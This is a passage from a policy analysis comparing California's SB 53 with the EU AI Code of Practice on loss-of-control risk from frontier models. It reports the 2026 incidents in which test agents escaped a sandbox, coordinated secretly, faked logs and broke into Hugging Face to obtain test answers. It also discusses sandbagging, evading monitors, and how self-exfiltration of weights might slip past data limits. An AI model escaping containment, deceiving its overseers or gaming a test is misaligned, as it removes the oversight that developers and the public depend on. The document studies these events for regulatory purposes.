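A model that scores 38% has reached Tier 1 but not Tiers 2 and 3, so the table satisfies the rule that at least one tier must be unreached. If a future model reached Tier 3, the company would have to add a fourth. The rule makes the company think about the next level of danger before a model reaches it, but reaching a tier makes a model unacceptable only if the company's own criteria provide for that.

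Basing tiers on capabilities is useful because capabilities are easier to measure than intentions, and a company that waited for a model to misbehave before restricting it would often act too late. But two agents with the same score of 38% could pose very different risks if only one of them regularly ignores orders to stop. The Code allows the company to include this tendency in its tiers but doesn't require it.

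The signatory must also apply its safety margin when it compares the model with its criteria. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. If the company chooses 15 percentage points, it needs Tier 2 safeguards at a measured score of 50 − 15 = 35%. The agent scored 38%, so the company must treat it as a Tier 2 model. With a margin of 10 points, the agent would have stayed in Tier 1.

The margin and the tiers are therefore equally important, and the company chooses both. AI Frontiers contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It argues that AI regulators should eventually set explicit limits too, but acknowledges that this is still hard for many AI risks because the methods are immature. This is fair, since nobody can currently show that an AI agent meets a one-in-a-billion standard, including a company that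 calls its own risk acceptable.

### The decision to proceed

Measure 4.2 contains the Code's most important duty. A signatory will proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding, so that the risks are acceptable and remain so. In particular, it must do all of the following:

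- as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it
- implement safety measures, security measures or both
- carry out another round of identification, analysis and acceptance determination

The words "as necessary" let the signatory choose between the options in the first item. For example, it might limit the agent to vetted customers instead of keeping it off the market. But the signatory must reassess the model, so it can't just install a new monitor and assume the problem is solved.

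Each systemic risk from the model must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. A model does not meet this requirement if its risk of loss of control is unacceptable, even if its biological weapons risk is acceptable. It also falls short if each risk is acceptable on its own but the combined risk is too high.

The duty to look ahead matters for open weights because recall, though a listed option, would achieve little once the weights are published. If a company expects that users will soon be able to remove a model's safeguards, it should act before publishing the weights.

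#### Which safeguards

Under Measure 5.1, safety measures must be appropriate and must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, given how the company distributes the model. A monitor may be enough when the company runs the model on its own servers, but it's useless when people run the model on their own computers, because they can delete the monitor.

The Code lists examples of safety mitigations but doesn't make any of them compulsory. Several suit loss of control, such as removing training data that could teach a model to disguise its reasoning, monitoring the model's behavior, or limiting access to a few users at first. A shutdown mechanism isn't on the list, which is odd because the Code defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut down a model. A signatory that couldn't shut its model down would struggle to call the risk of losing control acceptable, but no measure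 explicitly requires a shutdown mechanism.

#### Who decides

The signatory decides whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't specify who in the company must make this decision, although Commitment 8 requires clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk. One way to comply is to make an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products responsible for monitoring risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities because it considers this the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

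The AI Office doesn't approve the decision in advance. The company must send it documents but doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office thinks the company's tiers are far too high, it can object and use the Commission's powers under the AI Act, but the model may already be on the market by then.

A signatory that follows its own judgement could still breach Measure 4.2. Its tiers must be appropriate, its tests must be state of the art, and it must justify how its criteria keep the risks acceptable. A company that set its only loss-of-control tier at "the model takes over the world" would meet the requirement to include a tier the model has not reached, but would fail these other requirements.

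It's less clear whether a company may accept a risk because a competitor is already taking it. Some companies want "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let them develop more capable models if rivals deploy potentially unsafe ones. The signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

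The argument for such clauses is that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. For example, if a public model already explains how to make a poison, a second model that explains it adds little risk. The argument is weaker for loss of control because each model can escape separately. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second release nearly doubles the risk.

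### The Model Report

The signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it places the model on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold. For the agent, one such condition might be customers starting to use it without the second monitor.

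The report must also contain:

- a description of the model, including how the company uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the principles it is supposed to follow
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers bring out everything the model can do
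- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- plans for developing the model over the next six months
- information on changes to the wider risk landscape, for example that people can no longer easily read the model's chain of thought

The random samples help the AI Office check what a company reports. A company might report that its agent never tried to evade monitoring, while the samples show the agent repeatedly asking whether it was in a test. Five samples could easily miss rare behaviour, but the AI Office can ask for more. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

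A signatory sends its Model Report to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, stresses these conditions and thinks they greatly reduce public scrutiny. Its reading is closer to the text than that of AI Frontiers, which presents publication as a general requirement and a significant improvement. SB 53's transparency report is much shorter than the Model Report, but the public can read it.

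The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code gives the example of a model that gains access to additional tools. If letting a released model use the internet would undermine the company's earlier reasoning, the company must complete a new full assessment before making the change available. Under SB 53, the same company could avoid a new report by defining "substantial modification" narrowly. A signatory must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

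### A release in September 2027

The dates below assume that the company places the agent on the market on 15 September 2027. They ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1 July | The company notifies the Commission that it will have a systemic-risk model | Article 52(1) of the AI Act |
| 5 to 30 July | It publishes a call for outside evaluators | The Code's example of a search is 20 business days |
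| Thursday 29 July | It confirms its Safety and Security Framework | No later than four weeks after the notification |
| 2 to 27 August | Its own staff and the outside evaluators test the agent | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks |
| Thursday 5 August | The AI Office has the Safety and Security Framework by this date | Five business days after confirmation |
| Monday 30 August | The agent's score of 38% means that it needs Tier 2 safeguards, so the company doesn't proceed | Measure 4.2 |
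| Wednesday 1 September | Last possible day to confirm a Safety and Security Framework | Two weeks before placement |
| Monday 13 September | The company has added the safeguards and reassessed the agent, and determines that the risks are acceptable | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 |
| Wednesday 15 September | It places the agent on the market and gives the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim one | Measure 7.7 |
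| Wednesday 6 October | Last day for the full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one | 15 business days' delay |

The company must meet both deadlines for the Safety and Security Framework, so it has until the earlier one, which is 29 July in this example. The two-week deadline matters only if a company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release. This should be unusual, because companies can estimate training compute well in advance.

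An interim Model Report is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed test results or the outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office might therefore first see those results three weeks after release. If the Office then found a serious problem, the company could still switch off a hosted agent, but not one whose weights it had published on 15 September.

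The timetable also shows that a company could loosen its tiers just before a deployment decision, because the Code lets signatories update a Safety and Security Framework. CSET argues that defining the tiers beforehand prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk this late. But on Thursday 9 September, the company could raise Tier 2 from 50% to 60%. With the same margin, Tier 2 safeguards would then be necessary only at 45%, and the agent could go on sale without them. The AI Office would have to receive the new version within five business days, by 16 September, which is the day after the release.

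The company would have to explain the change in a changelog and justify the release in its Model Report. A tier raised only to fit a disappointing result would hardly be appropriate. The Code doesn't state that the two-week deadline applies to updates, and its rules on updates are in a separate measure. If the deadline did apply, as one could argue, the company couldn't release the agent under the new tier until 23 September. Changing a tier is harder to hide than having no tier, as CSET says, but a company could still change one.

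### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory has fewer duties for a new model that is no more dangerous than one the signatory already understands well. Appendix 2 calls the older model a safe reference model and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a new model might qualify with respect to cyberattacks but not loss of control.

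For the new model to qualify on loss of control, it must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests), apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference, for example in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

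The company then needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates are not required either. The model still needs a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already tested thoroughly. It may also become more important over time. The chapter's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years. Full outside testing of each one could occupy the few qualified evaluators with models well behind the frontier.

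However, the exemption could allow the release of some dangerous models without outside testing. Two agents may score equally well on a programming benchmark even though one resists shutdown more often. The company must account for such a difference in propensities only if it knows about it, and outside evaluators might have discovered it.

The reference model may also have had little testing. Any model that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without a full assessment under the Code, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception matters less each year because older models are mostly weaker.

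Small increases could also add up. A model that qualifies under the exemption can apparently become a reference model once its own assessment is complete and the AI Office has its Model Report. If each new model scored one percentage point higher than the last, and the company treated every increase as immaterial, the tenth would score ten points higher than the original without any outside evaluator having tested the new models. Appendix 2 requires a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in each comparison, but doesn't require a comparison with the original model.

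If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has up to six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Other rules may require it to act sooner. A serious incident with a similar model can require a new Model Report, and Measure 4.2 applies as soon as the company no longer considers the risk acceptable. But if the company still believes the newer model is safe, it can keep selling the model during those six months without the outside tests.

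## Do the duties apply while a model is still being trained, tested or used in-house?

Release triggers many of the duties in SB 53 and the Code, but a model can escape its developer's control before then. The developer may already be testing it with the safeguards switched off, connecting it to internal software and using it to help build its successor.

Both texts have some rules for this period. SB 53 requires large developers to have a policy on internal use and to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The Code covers a model's whole life cycle, but the AI Act, on which it is based, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how much that exemption covers.

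### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an internal test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. It had confined them to a sandbox, an environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

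Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It therefore remains unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack by responding earlier.

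Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several. The rate could be much higher for runs with a working internet connection, since many of the others may have been unable to reach outside systems.

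Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. Other incidents may remain unknown, because these companies mostly chose what to make public. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and this became public only when Reuters reported it months later.

A realistic test of hacking or escape is dangerous because the model must be free to try. Developers can't avoid this danger by testing less, because they would then know less about what their models can do. The Code asks signatories to consider the security risks of giving testers a model with few safeguards, and to protect the tests accordingly. SB 53 has no specific rule on how to test a dangerous model safely.

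### What SB 53 requires for unreleased models

SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so the law covers models that no customer will ever use. Of the ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, three in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) concern unreleased models directly:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
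- how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The company writes its own rules on these subjects and must then follow them, as it must for a release. Suppose it promises in its framework that no model will run unsupervised on the internal network until it passes a test for self-copying. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law even though no customer has the model.

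The statute doesn't define "extensively". One company might have 2,000 employees who each ask a model a few questions a day, while another has five researchers running 10,000 agents that write and execute code around the clock. The second company has far fewer users but a much greater risk of losing control. A sensible framework would therefore define extensive use by how much the model can do without supervision, but a company could count only employees and conclude that five of them don't amount to extensive use. It would still have to describe how it manages risk from internal use, because that item on the list has no minimum level of use.

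"Internal use" has no definition either. A company that tests its own model is using it internally in the ordinary sense of the words. Anyone who reports a critical safety incident to the state must indicate whether it was associated with internal use, so the legislature clearly thought that unreleased models could cause one too. But a developer might argue that testing is part of development, which the statute lists separately from use in its definition of catastrophic risk.

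SB 53 covers training least well. It doesn't require a review before or during training, and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model escapes 40% of the way through a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations, its training has used only 8 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer, because it has started training and intends to exceed the threshold, but on a literal reading the escaped model isn't yet a frontier model. A court might reject that reading because the law aims to reduce risks from development as well as use.

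It's also unclear whether the rule on securing weights covers self-exfiltration. A "party" in a statute normally means a person or an organisation, so a model that copies its own weights may not count as an "internal party". The duty to address models that circumvent oversight probably covers self-exfiltration, but only if it happens during internal use.

#### The summaries for the state

A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. Senator Wiener said during the bill's passage that an earlier version would have made companies publish these reports, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a Californian news outlet. The final law keeps them confidential and exempts them from the state's public records act.

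There are good reasons to keep the summaries secret, since a description of how a model evaded its monitors could help a thief or a later model. But outsiders then can't compare the summaries with the company's public statements. Only the Office can do that, and it doesn't receive the full assessment.

The schedule is slow for a model that could escape in days. If a company assesses a new internal model on 15 January and sends its summary on 31 March, the state learns of the risk 75 days later. Even with earlier notice, the Office couldn't order the company to stop using the model. The company must summarise "any" assessment, so if it made none, it has nothing to summarise. It would then have to reconcile that with its framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

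A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps in-house, since that duty begins with deployment. The public may not know the model exists. The ban on false statements still applies, so a company can't claim that its unreleased models pose no risk of escape if it has evidence that they do.

### The Code during development

Signatories to the Code promise to assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and Samwald and colleagues specify that this includes development before a model goes on the market. During that time a signatory must run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. It might define these by training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access or the tools the model can use.

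For example, a company could test for self-copying every time training compute doubles. Compute doubles four times between 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the company would test the model five times, including once at the start. It could add a test before first giving the model internet access. These tests needn't meet the Code's standards for a full assessment, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

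Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use of the model. A company that judges its partly trained model too likely to escape should therefore add safeguards before it continues training. It's less clear how thorough that judgement must be. The Code sets a firm deadline for a full assessment only before a model goes on the market, so a model that is never put on the market might never get one.

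The AI Office would also receive no Model Report on such a model. SB 53 gives the authorities more information than the Code does on this one point, because California receives regular summaries about internal use whether or not the company plans a release.

#### Protecting the weights

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A signatory must maintain this protection until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can already download.

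The company first sets a Security Goal, which lists the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Unlike SB 53, the Code explicitly counts AI models among possible insider threats.

Appendix 4 of the Code then lists objectives and a default way of meeting each one. The most relevant to loss of control are:

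| Objective | Default measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent copying to devices outside the company's control | Access controls, with an alert when someone or something tries |
| Make it harder to extract weights through an interface | Limits on how much data can leave |
| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines |
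| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Notice and stop malicious activity | Detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team that responds |

A limit on outgoing data can be effective at preventing a large model from sending out its weights, because they take up so much space. If the weights occupy 1,000 gigabytes, a model could send them all out in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second. If the company allows only one gigabyte per day, the transfer would take 1,000 days, and someone would have plenty of time to notice. But the limit would not stop a model from sending out a short piece of malicious code.

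Similarly, a register helps a company delete every authorised copy, but it won't list a copy the model has made in secret.

Signatories may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility is reasonable early in training, when a model can barely write a program. But a company that delays the sandbox has to predict when the model will become dangerous, and the model's abilities can improve faster than expected. SB 53 lists no such measures and requires the company only to describe its security practices and follow them.

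The table below compares the duties at each stage, assuming that the Code applies before a model goes on the market:

| Stage | SB 53 (large developers) | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Follow the framework's rules on securing weights | Lighter tests at trigger points, security measures, proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| Internal testing | The same, and probably the rules on internal use | The same, with secure conditions for the tests |
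| Internal use | Follow the rules on internal use, and send summaries to the state | The same as in training |
| Extensive internal use | Review assessments and safeguards as part of the decision | No separate rule |
| Release | Public transparency report | Full assessment and Model Report |

### Does the AI Act exempt testing and internal use?

The Code can't extend the AI Act to anything the Act excludes. If a signatory ignores the Code while training a model, it breaks its own promise, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act. So the Code's rules on development have legal force only if the Act itself covers development.

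Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act suggests that the duties don't apply before a model is placed on the market. It exempts research, testing and development up to that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. However, Article 55 suggests that the duties do apply, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models.

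One way to reconcile the two articles is to read all the Article 55 duties as starting only when a company places a model on the market. From then on, the company must address every systemic risk from the model, including risks that arose during development or that arise from further development. This reading gives effect to both articles, but a model could cause irreversible harm before the duty to prevent that harm began.

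The wider reading relies on a duty that the Act already imposes before release. Under Article 52(1), a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for systemic risk, and it could easily learn this during training. The exemption in Article 2(8) therefore can't be absolute. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to make a model safe, and the drafters could have written an equally clear rule on safety before release if they had wanted one.

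Recital 97 supports both sides. It says the obligations on general-purpose models should apply once a company has placed them on the market. They shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The most natural reading is that the exception for internal processes covers only models without systemic risk. A narrower reading is that "relevant" refers back to the general rule, so no obligations apply until the model is on the market.

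Suppose a company trains a systemic-risk model and uses it only to write the code for its successor. A model without systemic risk would be exempt in this position, because it isn't essential for serving customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The drafters presumably had in mind models that are being studied, but the wording also covers models that do the research. It would be unfortunate if this exempted automated AI research, which the Code treats as a possible source of loss of control.

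The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mostly support the wider reading. They treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. They also count a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential for serving others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that ran its customer service on an otherwise unreleased model could therefore be subject to all the duties. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and they leave it unclear whether the duties apply to a model that exists only in a laboratory.

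Articles carry more legal weight than recitals, guidelines or a voluntary code, so the exemption probably protects ordinary testing of a model that isn't yet on the market. It's less clear whether it still applies when a test goes wrong and affects other people. According to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx, legal experts thought the Act didn't cover the 2026 incidents, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market.

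The official has a point, since breaking into another company isn't research or testing in any normal sense. The exception for real-world testing is less helpful to the argument, because it concerns planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't plan this one. But the argument has a serious limitation, because if the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, it can't have required the developer to build a better sandbox beforehand.

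The argument for applying the Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to KQED, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before market placement doesn't obviously cover it, and OpenAI already had duties under Article 55. The fact that the attackers were agents wouldn't exempt OpenAI from those duties, because the European Commission's guidance for companies confirms that the rules for general-purpose models also apply to AI agents.

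### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it fits none of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident comfortably:

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | The agents broke into a platform that stores model weights | Death or injury, and evidence that the agents reached a frontier model's weights |
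| A catastrophic risk materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The agents left the sandbox and acted outside OpenAI's control | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Secret messages and partly faked activity logs | Possibly, proof of materially increased catastrophic risk |

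Because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, only the deception category could have made the attack reportable.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED writes that it expressly does. A company has nothing to report if it tests whether a model will lie to its monitors and the model does, but a model that unexpectedly lies during a hacking test can still cause a critical safety incident.

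It is harder to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena doubted it because the attack did little damage. However, risk concerns what could happen next. Hundreds of agents got out of their sandbox, coordinated and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, while concealing some of what they did. Agents that can do this could perhaps do the same to a hospital, where people would die. A company could reply that the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to attack a hospital, and that breaking into a software platform is poor evidence of the damage they could do elsewhere.

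The argument for reporting seems at least plausible. But the state announced that the attack fell below the threshold before the independent report on the faked logs came out in late August. SB 53 lets a developer amend a filed report, but it has no procedure for reconsidering a decision that no report was necessary.

If OpenAI broke a promise in its own framework about monitoring internal tests, it would have violated SB 53 whether or not the attack was a critical safety incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, relies on other laws.

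### Proposals to change the law in California

Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, has criticised the outcome. Shortly after the attack he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that there was more work to do. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it gave the state several ways to get involved. He also joined other lawmakers in calling on the leading companies to slow down.

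This claim is hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and either might have led OpenAI to investigate the irregular activity in May more seriously. But a way to shut a model down is useful only if someone notices that the model has escaped, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Wiener was also running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI.

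Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed so legislators could update it as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret doing so. Khanna would prefer a federal institute that regulates reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the attack.

OpenAI asked California for a stricter SB 53 on 21 August. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget reports that OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

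This would fill a real gap, because it would apply before release and wouldn't depend on anyone being hurt. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Consider three escapes:

- A model breaks into a bank and reads its customers' records. OpenAI's definition covers this.
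- A model breaks into a power company and shuts down a substation without being able to read anything confidential. The definition arguably doesn't cover this, because it requires both elements.
- A model rents a server with stolen money and copies its weights there. The definition probably doesn't cover this either, unless the model had to break into someone's systems to get the money.

The third case is closest to an irreversible loss of control. A better amendment would list self-exfiltration and unauthorised access to outside networks as incidents in themselves. OpenAI's wording also calls for monitoring but doesn't clearly require a company to report what it finds.

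The proposal doesn't appear to have changed the law so far. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California would need to ensure.

### The Hugging Face attack under the Code

If the Code applied to the test, OpenAI would have had duties before, during and after it. Before the test, it would have needed security measures suited to models with their safety filters switched off, including a sandbox. OpenAI had a sandbox, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The escape doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI broke the Code, because the Code requires developers only to reduce the risk.

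Appendix 4 also presents sandboxes mainly as a way to stop a model from stealing its own weights. The agents in the July attack acted on the outside world, but nothing in the accounts suggests that they stole their weights. A signatory could argue that its sandbox met the stated objective, but this would be a weak defence because the Code also requires detection tools, a team that responds to alerts, and a broader assessment of the risk of losing control.

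OpenAI's strongest duty during the test would have been to reconsider whether to continue. The irregular activity in May could have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. If OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen that the risk would soon be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would have required it to act before proceeding.

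After the attack, it would have been easy to argue that the company had a duty to report. The Code lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report to the AI Office within five days. An attack also gives the company a reason to update the Model Report for any model already on the market that was involved or is similar to one that was.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This doesn't prove that the companies accepted a legal duty to do so, since a company may prefer to inform a regulator early without conceding that the law requires it.

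### The Commission's response

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, didn't name the companies.

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent companies two sets of information requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It asked how companies protect their models against human, physical and AI-related risks, which is close to the subject of Appendix 4. The other set concerned training data and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies. The figure of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, reported in *AI companies get information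 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), therefore overstates the interest in loss of control.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), he said the Commission could demand measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on what companies report. For unreleased models, the power to demand such measures matters more than withdrawal or recall, which are of little use when nobody outside the company has received the model.

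By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Virkkunen defended the AI Act by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models. That is the wider reading of the Act, but she didn't explain how it fits with the exemption for testing.

A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) directly connected the requests to the summer's incidents. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies requests about the attacks. The topics Virkkunen mentioned match those of the August requests, so these requests may not have been new. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI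 must remain under human direction’*, describes the AI Office as investigating the two companies, but a request for information can come before any formal investigation.

When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. It was still seeking information from both companies in November. If it fines one of them over a test, the company will probably rely on Article 2(8), and the EU's courts may then have to decide how much of a model's development the AI Act covers.

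## How do developers turn loss of control into thresholds and release decisions?

SB 53 and the Code both let developers decide how much risk of losing control is too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a threshold, usually a description of how well a model can work alone and hide what it is doing. Only the related thresholds for automated AI research contain numbers, so companies still rely largely on their own judgement to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

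### Thresholds in the published frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for regulators and another for their own broader policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an older policy that tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. For SB 53, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers sabotage and loss of control and has a system of tiers.

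SB 53 makes only a company's frontier AI framework binding, so the company could argue that it can legally drop a safeguard that appears only in its voluntary policy.

The table shows the thresholds closest to loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework, Anthropic's voluntary policy and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Threshold | How the company measures it | What follows |
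|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers of autonomy, deception and unauthorised action | Proxy tests before deployment, then a judgement on all the evidence | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Anthropic | People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | The company's own assessment of abilities, tendencies and monitoring | It publishes the assessment in a Risk Report |
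| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Cost comparisons and the pace of progress | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
| Google | A model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | "Early warning" tests | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
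| Google | Models substantially speed up AI progress, or can do the work of any of its AI research teams | Tests, and data on Google's own progress | A safety case before deployment, and stronger protection of the weights |

#### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats the Code's wording and adds two of SB 53's pathways: evasion of control, and autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

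A Tier 1 model can finish well-defined coding tasks and may deliberately underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade many kinds of tests, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

Tier 2 is hard to test for because it includes the ability to evade tests. A tester could tell a model to hide flaws in a program and count how many get past expert reviewers. If 60 out of 100 get past, the model clearly has some of this ability. If only five do, the model may lack the ability or may have held back. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem and treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

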